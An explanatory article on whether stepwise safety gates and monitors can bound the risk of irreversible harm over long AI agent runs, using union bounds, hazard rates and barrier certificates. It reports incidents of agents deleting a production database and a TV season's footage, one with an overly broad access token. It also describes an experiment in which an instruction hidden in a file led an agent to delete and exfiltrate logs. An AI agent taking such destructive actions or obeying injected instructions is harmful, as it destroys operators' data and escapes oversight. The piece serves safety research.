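# Whether stepwise checks can bound the risk of long agent runs

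## What an agent run is and what a bound on its risk would say

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools. A user gives it a goal in plain language, and the model pursues it by running commands, editing files, querying databases or sending messages. It receives the result of each action before choosing the next. Some actions can do irreparable damage, so developers often place an automatic safety check between the model and its tools. The check usually applies to one proposed action at a time.

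Whoever is responsible for the system worries less about any single action than about how likely the agent is to do the damage at some point if left to work from start to finish. Whether testing single actions can establish that probability, and under what assumptions, is largely a question of probability theory. Control engineers worked on versions of it for physical machines before language models existed.

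### The loop

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long agent tasks, separates the agent itself, the model and prompting that choose actions, from the harness, the surrounding software that keeps the loop going. On each pass, the harness gives the model the history of prompts, actions and replies so far. The model proposes a tool call, such as a command that deletes a directory. A gate checks the proposal and allows or blocks it. If the gate allows the call, the tool runs, its output joins the history, and the next pass begins. The loop ends when the agent finishes, gives up or runs out of time, or when a person steps in. A run is one complete sequence of steps from start to stop, also called a trajectory or an episode.

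Papers often call the gate a "shield" or "safety filter". Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, describe it as a list of the actions the agent may take in each situation, always including a halt that hands control to a human. Designers choose separately whether the harness ends the run after a refusal or lets the model try again. In Baheri and Wei's experiments with language models, the model can try again until the fourth refusal in a row, which triggers the halt. A blocked proposal does not count as a step, since it does not change the environment.

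### Runs that last for days

In August 2026 dozens of Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that the work took 11 days and was largely autonomous. According to the accompanying timeline, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the goal. The final proof rests on 29,511 theorems, each of which the agents posted and proved as a separate unit on a shared platform, so the team must have taken at least tens of thousands of actions, too many for anyone to sensibly approve each by hand.

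A later repeat of the project had a gate in the sense used here. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes 1,000 agents that reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours, each in a sandbox cut off from the internet. A classifier examined every shell command and file edit before it could run, and a second monitor, outside the loop, reviewed the team's actions. Long runs also have uses outside mathematics. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (2026), a guide for software designers, covers agents for tasks that take days or weeks.

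The horizon, written $T$, is the number of steps a risk bound covers. The evaluation group METR popularized a different measure, the "time horizon", which is the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes at a fixed rate such as 50%. METR's recent update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), concerns what agents can do. A risk bound depends on the number of steps, and two agents may need 40 and 4,000 steps for the same day of human work. Published bounds still cover far fewer steps than the Fermat runs; in Baheri and Wei's file-system experiment, for example, $T$ is 10.

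### Unsafe states

An unsafe state is an irreversible condition that the run must not reach. In October 2026, an agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped the finished season of a television show, destroying months of work (Tom's Hardware, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*). Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, identifies the deleted material as the final cut of a Swedish reality competition.

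It can be hard to say whether an outcome "cannot be undone". In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a company that handles bookings for car rental firms. The deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). An account collected by the AI Incident Database (2026) reports that the data was later recovered with help from the company's cloud provider, so the loss was not strictly irreversible. An operator can still reasonably count "production database deleted" as unsafe, because unsafe outcomes have to be defined before the run, when the operator cannot count on recovering the data.

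The PocketOS deletion also had earlier causes. SC Media's *AI coding agent deletes production database in seconds* traces it to a credential mismatch in a test environment, after which the agent used an access token with very broad permissions. A single call deleted the database, but the agent could make that call only because it already had the necessary access.

In mathematical treatments, unsafe states are final, meaning that a run that enters one stays there. This loses no accuracy if the harm is permanent, and it simplifies the analysis, because "the run was unsafe at some point up to step $T$" then means the same as "the run is unsafe at step $T$".

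### The bound

Write $s_t$ for the state after $t$ steps and $U$ for the set of unsafe states. The target is

$$\Pr[\,s_t \in U \text{ for some } t \le T\,] \le \delta .$$

In words, the probability that the run ever enters an unsafe state within $T$ steps is at most $\delta$. With $\delta = 0.01$ and $T = 500$, out of 1,000 runs from the same starting point one would expect at most ten to do irreversible harm during their first 500 actions. (Baheri and Wei bound the same quantity but call the ceiling $\varepsilon$, and use $\delta$ for the chance that their data misled them. Here $\delta$ is always the ceiling on harm.)

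The formula doesn't specify which agent chooses the actions, so one can prove it for a particular agent or for every agent that might sit behind the gate. Baheri and Wei do the latter, taking the worst case over all agents whose executed actions the gate permits, including ones that deliberately seek harm. They do so because developers replace models within months, and an argument tied to one model soon goes out of date.

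"Each action is safe with probability 0.999" is a weaker claim than a bound on the risk of a whole run, because it covers only one action and doesn't include $T$. It also leaves unclear whether an action counts as "safe" if it does no harm itself but makes harm possible. In Baheri and Wei's file-system sandbox, one route to disaster starts when the agent gives itself write access to a production directory before it has confirmation, and ends when it writes or deletes there. Gaining access destroys nothing, so a check that only tests whether the proposed action causes damage now would allow it.

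Guarantees over several steps come closer to a bound on the whole run. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) discusses earlier work on contracts that hold with at least a stated probability over windows of $k$ steps. But if $k$ is smaller than the run length $T$, the run contains more than one such window, and the guarantee for each window still has to be extended to the whole run.

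Most safety benchmarks report averages over tasks. Bensalem and colleagues, for example, cite an older result in which none of sixteen popular agents scored above 60% on AgentSafetyBench. Such a number depends on the mix of tasks as much as on the agent, as one of Baheri and Wei's experiments shows. They ran a small open model, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, for 150 episodes without a gate. In 39 of them, they hid an instruction in the first file the agent read, telling it to delete the production logs and mail them out. The model ended up unsafe in 20.7% of all episodes, but these were 31 of the 39 attacked episodes and none of the other 111. If only one episode in a hundred had been attacked, and attacks had succeeded at the same rate, the average risk would have been about 0.8%. An operator might accept that average, even though roughly four in five attacked runs would still end in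 harm.

The run-level bound is also an average over everything that can happen after the start. A run that began with a risk below $\delta$ can therefore reach a point halfway through where the risk is far above $\delta$. The bound still holds, because such points are unlikely enough at the start to keep the average risk below $\delta$. Reasoning about this properly requires probabilities that change as the history grows, which are easier to explain with numbers.

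### An agent with four states

For example, an agent that tidies up a file system is always in one of four states: R (read-only access), W (write permission), D (done) or H (harm, such as a deleted production database). The agent starts in R, and at each step it moves as follows.

| From | to R | to W | to D | to H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R (read-only) | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| W (write permission) | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.02 |
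| D (done) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| H (harm) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

D and H are final. An agent in W has to give the permission back before it can finish. No single step leads from R to H, so harm always passes through W, much as it passed through the broad token at PocketOS. The numbers describe the agent with its gate already in place, so the 0.02 is the harm that still gets through.

The four letters are an abstract state, a short description that stands in for the full history. Baheri and Wei's sandbox uses a slightly more detailed abstract state, which records whether the agent is in the protected directory, whether it has write capability, whether it has confirmation, and whether it has already issued a destructive call.

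### Probability given the history

The entries in the table are transition probabilities, the chances of each next state given the current one. If the model represents actions separately, these chances also depend on the action. For example, a read in Baheri and Wei's sandbox obtains confirmation with probability 0.5.

A conditional probability is a probability worked out after taking some known facts into account, and here the known facts are the history $h_t$ up to step $t$. The conditional risk at a step is the probability of entering an unsafe state at that step given this history,

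$$\Pr[\,s_{t+1} \in U \mid h_t\,],$$

for a run that has not yet come to harm. In R it is 0 and in W it is 0.02. Suppose that at some moment 50 runs out of 1,000 are in W and the other 950 are in R. One would expect one of the thousand to reach H at the next step, an average risk of 0.001. No run actually faces that risk. For the 50 it is twenty times higher, and for the rest it is zero.

Conditional expectation extends conditional probability from events to quantities. It is the average next value of some number, given the history. If reaching H destroys 1,000 files and no other move destroys any, the expected loss at the next step is 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 files for a run in W, and zero for a run in R. The expectation therefore changes as the run proceeds. States can also be given scores other than lost files. A barrier function is a score chosen so that limits on its expected rise at each step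 bound the risk of the whole run.

There are far too many possible histories to work out the conditional risk for each one separately. The Markov property avoids this problem by assuming that, given the current state and action, the rest of the history does not change the odds of what comes next. In the example, a run that has just gained write permission and a run that has held it for fifty steps both face a 0.02 chance of harm at the next step. A separate assumption is that the table stays the same throughout the run, which is not trivial for work that lasts weeks. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* treats changes in the world while an agent waits as a design problem in its own right.

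The strength of the Markov assumption depends on what the model leaves out. The four-state example has no actions in it, so each number combines the agent's choice, the gate's verdict and the file system's response. For the Markov property to hold, the agent's choices must depend only on which of the four states it is in, and there is no obvious reason to expect that of a language model that can see its whole transcript. Baheri and Wei assume less. They let the agent use the entire history to choose its action, and require only that the environment's response depend on nothing beyond the current state and action. This is easier to believe of a file system, which carries out a delete command the same way whoever issued it, provided that the action or the state records the path and every other relevant argument.

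## Why small risks at each step add up over a run

The simplest way to bound the risk of a run is to combine one number per step, ignoring states. Suppose each step of an agent does irreversible harm with probability at most 0.001. Over 1,000 steps, this limits the total risk to 63% if 0.001 bounds the risk among runs that are still unharmed, but it gives no limit if 0.001 bounds only the average over all runs.

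### Two ways to combine the steps

Let $A_t$ be the event that step $t$ does irreversible harm, counted even if an earlier step already did some. The run comes to harm if at least one of these events happens. The union bound, also known as Boole's inequality, is

$$\Pr[A_1 \cup \dots \cup A_T] \;\le\; \Pr[A_1] + \dots + \Pr[A_T].$$

The probability that a run contains a harmful step is at most the sum of the probabilities that each step is harmful. Across a large number of runs, there are at least as many harmful steps as harmed runs, because every harmed run contains at least one harmful step. The bound is loose only because a run with several harmful steps is counted once for each of them. The argument holds however the steps influence each other. If each of the $T$ steps in a run has a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ of being harmful, the probability that the run is harmed is at most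 $T\varepsilon$.

The chain-rule bound needs stronger information. Let $\lambda_t$ be the probability that step $t$ does harm, given that no earlier step did. In survival statistics this is the hazard. To survive $t$ steps, a run has to survive $t-1$ steps and then avoid harm at the next one, so the survival probabilities multiply:

$$\Pr[\text{no harm in } T \text{ steps}] = (1-\lambda_1)(1-\lambda_2)\cdots(1-\lambda_T).$$

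If every $\lambda_t$ is at most $\varepsilon$, the probability of harm is at most $1-(1-\varepsilon)^T$.

Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, proves both rules for chains of calibrated decisions but points out that the chain-rule bound is hard to apply in practice. The bound requires a classifier's error rate among cases that got through the earlier stages without a failure, while standard calibration methods control the error rate over all inputs.

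The hazard $\lambda_t$ is an average over harm-free histories. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from the hazard after one particular history, which is the conditional risk defined earlier. A ceiling on the conditional risk after every harm-free history is also a ceiling on $\lambda_t$, so it's enough for the chain-rule bound. But even when $\lambda_t$ is below a ceiling, the conditional risk after some histories can be above it.

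The chain-rule bound gives these totals:

| Risk per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

Both bounds depend mainly on the product $T\varepsilon$. When it is small, they almost agree. When it reaches 1, the union bound is 100%, which makes it useless, while the chain-rule bound is still about 63%. Under either bound, keeping the total risk at 1% over 10,000 steps requires a per-step risk of about one in a million.

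If the risk is constant and the steps are independent, a tester would need about three million harmless steps in a row to be 95% confident that the risk per step is below one in a million. Observing 300 whole runs of 10,000 steps without harm takes the same number of steps, but it directly supports a total risk below 1% per run and requires only that the runs be independent of each other.

Many steps, such as reading a harmless file, carry no risk, so the bounds can leave them out. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), which analyses how agents come to break standing safety constraints, counts safety-critical opportunities instead of dialogue turns. An agent that takes 10,000 steps but has only 50 chances to do damage can meet a 1% target with a risk of about 1 in 5,000 at each chance. Designers can also allow some steps more risk than others, as long as the total stays within the target.

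### Why per-step numbers alone give nothing better

Each bound is tight, meaning some process attains it exactly. An agent that does harm with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step, independently of everything before, attains the chain-rule bound. Its total risk is $1-(1-\varepsilon)^T$.

An agent can reach the union bound of 100% by secretly picking one of its 1,000 steps at random before it starts and doing harm at that step. Each step is harmful with probability 0.001, yet every run includes a harmful step. The chain-rule bound of 63% doesn't apply because the hazard rises during the run, to 0.002 after 500 harmless steps and to 1 after 999.

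An agent with the same per-step figures can also be much safer. Suppose that one run in 1,000 does harm at every step and the rest do none. The probability of harm is then 0.001 both at each step and over the whole run. A per-step average of 0.001 is therefore compatible with any whole-run risk from 0.1% to 100%. To narrow that range, we need to know something about how the failures coincide or the situations in which they occur.

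In the four-state example, the conditional risk never exceeds 0.02. At $T=100$, the union bound is 2, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. The chain-rule bound is $1-0.98^{100}$, or about 87%. The actual probability of reaching H in 100 steps is about 9%.

The bounds are loose because they treat every step as if the agent had write permission. On average, a run spends only about 4.5 of its 100 steps in W, so its probability of harm is about $4.5 \times 0.02 = 0.09$. This is the union bound's sum with the actual probability of harm at each step in place of the ceiling. The sum is exact here because a run can enter H only once, so no harm is counted twice. But calculating the 4.5 requires the whole transition table. An operator who knows only the 0.02 can't rule out an agent that has write permission from the start and never gives it up, and for that agent 87% is correct.

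Wang and colleagues give another example, a three-state model in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability 0.03, and a contaminated run fails with probability 0.05. If contaminated runs never recover, about 90% of runs fail within 100 steps. If they recover with probability 0.25 per step, about 40% do. The worst one-step risk is 0.05 in both cases, so the chain-rule bound on the probability of failure within 100 steps is 99.4% in both.

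### When failures coincide

When failures tend to fall in the same runs, fewer runs have at least one. For two stages with failure probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and probability $q_{12}$ that both fail, the chance of at least one failure is exactly

$$p_1 + p_2 - q_{12}.$$

In Li's worked example, each of two stages fails 5% of the time. If the failures are independent, 9.75% of runs contain at least one. With a correlation of about 0.3, this falls to 8.3%, while the chance that both stages fail rises from 0.25% to 1.7%. Positive correlation between two stages therefore lowers the risk in a chain where any single failure is enough for harm. Engineers usually worry about correlated failures because they raise the risk in a backup system, which fails only when both parts fail.

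With three or more stages, pairwise correlations no longer determine the total risk. Li constructs two three-stage processes. In both, each stage fails half the time and each pair of stages fails together 27% of the time.

| Failures in the run | Process A | Process B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 4% |
| Exactly one | 0% | 69% |
| Exactly two | 69% | 0% |
| All three | 4% | 27% |
| At least one | 73% | 96% |

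If the failures were independent, the total would be 87.5%, so the total can be higher than under independence even when every pair is positively correlated. To guarantee that it is no higher, Li uses a stronger condition called association, which applies to all the stages jointly.

Extending the two-stage formula by subtracting the overlap of every pair gives a lower bound on the risk. In this example the bound is $1.5 - 3 \times 0.27 = 0.69$, which is below the true risk of both processes. An operator who treated it as a ceiling would be overconfident.

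The spanning-tree bound is a valid alternative that subtracts only enough overlaps to link all the stages without forming a loop, which means two overlaps for three stages. Here it gives $1.5 - 2 \times 0.27 = 0.96$, exactly the risk of process B. The bound holds because, if the stages are added one at a time, each linked to one already added, a new stage increases the total only through runs in which it fails and no earlier stage did. There can't be more of those than runs in which it fails and the stage it is linked to does not.

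Li measured how much overlap between failures helps in a two-stage system for detecting network attacks. A language model first sorts traffic into five categories, then identifies which of four variants an attack is. At each stage, a calibration method called conformal prediction turns the model's scores into a set of labels that should contain the right one with a chosen probability. A stage fails when the right label is missing from its set. The study tested six open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on each of two datasets. Each stage was allowed to fail 5% of the time, so the union bound on the chance of at least one failure was 10%.

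On average, at least one stage failed in 7.3% of cases. Certifying a rate below 10% requires auditing labelled samples and adding a margin for sampling error. When the audit checked both stages on the same samples and counted every case with at least one failure, the certified upper limit averaged 8.6%, which is 13.7% tighter than the union bound. The modular certificate, which combines a separate upper limit for each stage with a lower limit on how often both fail together, was only 0.6% tighter than the union bound. It is meant for stages that cannot be recalibrated together, such as those from different vendors.

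Even the joint audit improved on the union bound in only seven of the twelve combinations, including all six on the dataset where failures were clearly correlated. It also needed 3,500 test samples on one dataset and 1,376 on the other. An earlier audit with 397 and 109 samples produced an average ceiling of 12.4%, worse than the union bound, which needs no audit.

The correlation seems to come from the inputs. On the dataset where failures were correlated, using different models for the two stages left the correlation at about 0.51, while shuffling the samples between stages removed it. Some samples are apparently hard for every model, which suggests that changing the model at one stage would not make the two stages' failures independent.

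These certificates also depend on deployment resembling the audit. When Li ran the first stage on traffic from the other dataset, its label sets never included the right answer in any of the twelve tests, even where the model's top guess was right 78% of the time.

This is modest encouragement at best for long runs. With two equally risky stages, even perfectly overlapping failures could only halve the total risk. Overlap could reduce the total far more over thousands of steps, but Li's experiments cover only two stages, and pairwise audits may miss much of the dependence in longer chains.

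### Whether real agents fail at a constant rate

The chain-rule bound requires only a ceiling on the hazard that holds at every step, so errors need not be constant or independent. Whether the hazard is constant matters when someone estimates it from short tests and extrapolates to long runs. Nearly all the evidence concerns mistakes and failed tasks, so it may show how failure rates change over a run, but not how often agents do irreversible harm.

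In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a human would need for the task. Ord reasoned that long tasks consist of many subtasks, and that failing any one of them means failing the whole task. Success rates would then decay exponentially with task length. Doubling the length would square the success rate, and an agent that succeeds half the time on hour-long tasks would reach 99% only on tasks of under a minute.

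The model fitted METR's data on 170 tasks reasonably well. It predicts that the task length an agent completes 80% of the time is about a third of the length it completes 50% of the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured 15 minutes at 80% and 59 minutes at 50%, so the shorter length was about a quarter of the longer one.

In February 2026, Ord gave up the constant-hazard hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepting a reanalysis that used Weibull curves. These curves have an extra parameter $k$ for how the hazard changes. A $k$ of 1 means a constant hazard, and a smaller value means a falling one. The estimates were clearly below 1 for every model, mostly near 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. On this reading, the longer an agent has gone without failing, the less likely it is to fail in the next minute.

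Even if that is right, it gives little information about rare failures. The Weibull curve fits the data about as well as the log-logistic curve METR uses, but the task length at which an agent is 99% reliable is one-twentieth as long on the Weibull curve. Safety bounds usually concern failure rates of 1% or lower, where the choice of curve matters most.

Zhao (2026) makes a more basic objection in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. METR's curves compare different tasks, each at a single length, so they can't show what happens as an agent works through one task. Suppose an agent fails at 10% per minute on half of its tasks and at 1% per minute on the other half. Although neither rate changes, the combined failure rate starts at 5.5% and falls towards 1%, because after an hour almost all the surviving attempts are on the easier tasks. Ord noted this possibility in a footnote to the original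 paper. Zhao proves that the usual success curves cannot rule out a hazard that rises within each task.

The same problem affects safety data. If a few runs contain an attack, harm will tend to occur early in those runs. The average hazard among the remaining runs will then fall, even if no individual run has become safer.

Repeated attempts at the same task help separate hard tasks from bad luck. When Zhao used METR's repeated runs this way, no valid estimate gave clear evidence of a falling hazard, and several of the strongest models appeared to have a rising one. However, this conclusion holds only if the opening steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps in a short task.

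Zhao tested that assumption with chains of simple arithmetic, and it failed. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B attempted 100 problems eight times at each of two lengths. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the problem ended there, but in 573 of 800 when the problem continued to step 48. With a second model, gpt-oss-20b, doubling the length from 48 to 96 steps lowered success on the first 48 by 31.5 percentage points. Longer lists of numbers in the prompt explained the largest part of the effect in both models. These were not agent tasks, but the result gives reason not to measure a per-step error rate in short runs and multiply it by a larger $T$.

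According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's current tasks, which limits how well its data apply to runs that last for days.

Experiments that score each step separately mostly find that accuracy falls during a run. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary of numbers and asked them to keep a running total. At a constant 99% accuracy per step, a model would have about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. Without written reasoning, Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first step, but its chance of an error-free run fell below 50% within 15 turns. Part of the decline came from models repeating the pattern of their own earlier errors. Models that reason before answering largely avoided this. GPT-5 with reasoning could carry out more than 2,100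 steps in a single turn.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine models, most of them older, on four kinds of synthetic task. Of three simple curves, the one that assumes a constant success rate per step fit best in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task. But average accuracy fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third, so this curve can fit final outcomes well even when the rate is not constant.

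Mittal's projections also show how misleading an average rate can be. The mean reliability was 0.61 per step. Raising that to the eighth power gives a success rate of about 2% over eight steps, but the projected figure is 42%. Averaging over models and tasks with very different reliabilities could produce the higher figure.

An error in a step may also never affect the outcome of a run, or may do so only much later. *ReflectPO* (2026) used a stronger model to grade the steps of Qwen3-8B on two tool-use benchmarks. At least 79% of runs on each benchmark contained an error, but the agent later recovered from about 19% of the erroneous steps. In 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, Wang and colleagues traced the original fault to a point typically 18% of the way through, and the failure typically became visible after another 67% of the run. Errors linked across that much of a run are not independent.

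Very low error rates are possible on narrow tasks. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that completed a million-step task without a mistake by splitting it into the smallest possible steps. If errors were independent and equally likely at each step, one such run would still be statistically consistent with an error rate of up to three in a million. At that rate, a 10,000-step run would have a 3% chance of at least one error.

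## How a barrier function turns a one-step test into a bound on the whole run

The union and chain-rule bounds assign every step the risk of the worst state. A barrier function instead gives each state its own score, which is low where a run is far from harm and at least 1 where harm has happened. If the expected score rises slowly enough from one step to the next, a run that starts with a low score is unlikely ever to reach 1. The expected rise can be checked one step at a time, and a result from the mathematics of gambling extends that check to a bound on the whole run.

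### Bets that don't favour the gambler

Suppose a gambler with 10 dollars bets on fair coin flips. Whatever the stake, the expected fortune after the next flip equals the present fortune. Mathematicians call such a sequence of fortunes a martingale. At a roulette wheel the average bet loses money, so the expected next fortune is lower than the present one. A supermartingale covers both cases. It is a random quantity $M_t$ whose expected next value, given the history, is never above its present value:

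$$\mathbb{E}[M_{t+1}\mid h_t]\;\le\; M_t .$$

*Some Basic Ideas in Stochastic Stability* (Kushner, 1974) explains the term the same way, as a player's successive fortunes in an unfair game. The inequality holds at every bet no matter how the player uses the history, for example by doubling the stake after each loss.

Now suppose the gambler cannot borrow and plans to stop on reaching 100 dollars. Choosing when to stop cannot make an unfavourable game favourable, so the expected final fortune is at most 10 dollars. If the gambler reaches 100 dollars with probability $p$, the expected final fortune is at least $100p$, because every other outcome is worth zero or more. So $p$ is at most 10%, however long the gambler plays. It is exactly 10% in a fair game with one-dollar stakes that continues until the gambler has either 100 dollars or nothing.

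Ville's inequality is the general version. If $M_t$ is a supermartingale that never goes below zero, then for any threshold $\lambda > 0$,

$$\Pr[\,M_t \ge \lambda \text{ for some } t\,]\;\le\;\frac{M_0}{\lambda}.$$

The proof, which *SCARCE* (2026) gives in nearly this form, stops the game at the first crossing. Let $N_t$ follow $M_t$ until the first step at which $M_t \ge \lambda$, and keep $N_t$ fixed from then on. A fixed value does not rise, so $N_t$ is also a supermartingale, and its expected value at any step $T$ is at most $M_0$. If $M_t$ has reached $\lambda$ by step $T$, then $N_T \ge \lambda$. Otherwise $N_T \ge 0$. Therefore

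$$M_0 \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[N_T]\;\ge\;\lambda\,\Pr[\,M_t\ge\lambda \text{ for some } t\le T\,].$$

Dividing by $\lambda$ gives the bound up to step $T$. Since $M_0/\lambda$ does not depend on $T$, the bound also holds with no time limit.

For one fixed step, Markov's inequality gives the bound $M_0/\lambda$. *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) describes Ville's inequality as extending this from a single time to an infinite horizon. Applying Markov's inequality at each of $T$ steps and adding the results would give $T M_0/\lambda$, with the same factor of $T$ that makes the union bound useless for long runs. Ville's inequality avoids this factor because it uses how each value depends on the previous one.

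Kushner notes that the inequality can hold with equality if we know only the one-step condition, so it cannot be improved in general. In practice it loses some accuracy when the process jumps well past the threshold, but *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) still calls it "quite tight".

### The four conditions

Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2026), in *Stochastic Barrier Certificates in the Presence of Dynamic Obstacles*, give the standard definition. A stochastic barrier function $B$ assigns a number to every state so that, for some constants $\alpha,\beta\ge 0$:

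1. $B(s)\ge 0$ in every state.
2. $B(s)\ge 1$ in every unsafe state.
3. $B(s)\le\alpha$ in every state where the run may start.
4. $\mathbb{E}[B(s_{t+1})\mid s_t=s]\le B(s)+\beta$ in every safe state.

The probability that a run enters an unsafe state within $T$ steps is then at most

$$\alpha+\beta T .$$

Ville's inequality does not apply to $B$ directly, because the expected score may rise by $\beta$ at each step. The remedy is to add all the permitted rises at the start and take one away at each step. Define

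$$M_t = B(s_t)+\beta\,(T-t),$$

which is the current score plus $\beta$ times the number of steps left. While the run is safe, condition 4 gives

$$\mathbb{E}[M_{t+1}\mid h_t]\;\le\; B(s_t)+\beta+\beta\,(T-t-1)\;=\;M_t .$$

Unsafe states are final, so we can hold the score fixed once a run enters one, and $M_t$ cannot increase after that. Hence $M_t$ is a nonnegative supermartingale up to step $T$, and it starts at no more than $\alpha+\beta T$. When a run enters an unsafe state, $M_t\ge 1$. By Ville's inequality with $\lambda=1$, the probability that a run enters an unsafe state by step $T$ is therefore at most $\alpha+\beta T$.

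*Bounding Stochastic Safety* (Cosner, Culbertson and Ames, 2024) uses the same construction for robots. Its function measures safety instead of danger, so the signs are reversed and the expected value is allowed to fall by up to a constant at each step.

To guarantee a risk of at most $\delta$, we need $\alpha+\beta T\le\delta$. A starting score of 0.005 and an expected rise of 0.00001 per step would meet the target of 1% over 500 steps. The scores need not be probabilities or measure anything in particular. Any function that meets the four conditions gives a correct bound, though the bound will be weak if the function is badly chosen.

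If $\beta=0$, the score itself is a supermartingale and the bound is $\alpha$ for every horizon. An operator could then leave the agent running for a week or a year on the same certificate. Many systems cannot meet the condition $\beta=0$.

### The file-system agent

In the four-state example, give R (read-only access) a score of 0.1, W (write permission) 0.2, D (done) 0 and H (harm) 1. The one-step test then needs two calculations, one for each state in which the run is still going:

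| State | Score now | Expected next score |
|---|---|---|
| R | 0.1 | 0.90 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.100 |
| W | 0.2 | 0.18 × 0.1 + 0.80 × 0.2 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.198 |

Neither expected score is higher than the current score, so $\beta=0$. A run starting from R therefore comes to harm with probability at most 10%, whether it lasts 100 steps or a million. The chain-rule bound for 100 steps was 87%.

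The exact risk over an unlimited run is about 9.1%. The small difference from the bound comes from W, where the score falls by 0.002 per step on average, while the test requires only that it not rise. An average run spends about 4.5 steps in W, so the difference is about 4.5 × 0.002 = 0.009, or 0.9 percentage points.

The bound stays at 10% because runs finish. If the agent had a 5% chance of staying in R instead of finishing, and so never reached D, no useful certificate with $\beta=0$ would exist. The test in R would require $B(W)\le B(R)$, and the test in W would then require $B(R)\ge 1$. This is correct, because an agent that keeps returning to W forever will eventually do harm. Noise has the same effect in physical systems. Cosner and colleagues describe a system whose random disturbances push it out of the safe region with a probability of at least 30% at every step, even under the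 best possible control.

The union bound comes from the crudest barrier function, which scores H as 1 and every other state as 0. The expected next score is then the probability of harm at the next step, which is 0 in R and 0.02 in W. So $\alpha=0$, $\beta=0.02$, and the bound is $0.02\,T$. Because this function gives R and W the same score, the bound adds 0.02 for every step, even those spent in R.

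A third function lies between these two, with $B(R)=0$, $B(W)=0.08$ and $\beta=0.004$. In R, the expected next score is 0.05 × 0.08 = 0.004. In W, it is 0.80 × 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.084. Each is exactly 0.004 above the current state's score, so the bound for a run starting in R is $0.004\,T$.

| Score in R | Score in W | $\beta$ | Bound for 10 steps | Bound for 100 steps | Bound for 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
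| 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 20% | none | none |
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.004 | 4% | 40% | none |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

All three certificates are valid, so an operator can use whichever gives the lowest bound for a given horizon. Certificates with a low starting score are better suited to short runs, and those with a low $\beta$ to long ones.

The score can also depend on how many steps are left. Mazouz and colleagues use a separate function and a separate allowance $\beta_i$ for each remaining step, which gives the bound $\alpha+\beta_1+\dots+\beta_T$. They prove it by working backwards from the last step. They wanted to handle unsafe regions that move, such as other vehicles on known paths. An ordinary barrier function could handle these if each vehicle's position were added to the state, but the larger state makes a suitable function much harder to compute. In their experiments the time-dependent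 version also gave tighter bounds.

### Multiplicative versions

A different one-step test limits the proportion of safety lost instead of the amount. Call $1-B(s)$ the margin of a state, and give every unsafe state a score of exactly 1, so that its margin is zero. Suppose that in every safe state the expected next margin is at least a fraction $\rho$ of the present one. After $T$ steps the expected margin is at least $\rho^T(1-B(s_0))$. Unharmed runs have a margin of at most 1 and harmed runs have none, so the probability of staying safe is at least the expected margin. The risk is therefore at most

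$$1-\rho^{T}\,(1-B(s_0)).$$

With the crude scores of 1 for H and 0 elsewhere, the margin in W is 1 and the expected next margin is 0.98, so $\rho=0.98$ and the bound is $1-0.98^T$. This is the chain-rule bound. Both ways of combining per-step numbers are therefore barrier certificates with these uninformative scores.

In terms of scores, the test is $\mathbb{E}[B(s_{t+1})\mid s_t=s]\le\rho B(s)+(1-\rho)$. With $\beta=1-\rho$, the score may rise on average by nearly the full $\beta$ when it is low, but by less when it is high. This test is stricter, but its bound never exceeds 100%. If $\rho$ is below 1, the bound still approaches 100% as the horizon grows, so only the supermartingale case gives a useful bound for runs of unlimited length.

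Chen, Li and Yin (2025), in *On the Construction of Barrier Certificates*, analyse a version in which the multiplier and the added constant can vary separately. With $\mathbb{E}[B(s_{t+1})\mid s_t=s]\le\rho B(s)+\beta$, the bound is

$$\rho^{T}B(s_0)+\beta\,(1+\rho+\dots+\rho^{T-1}),$$

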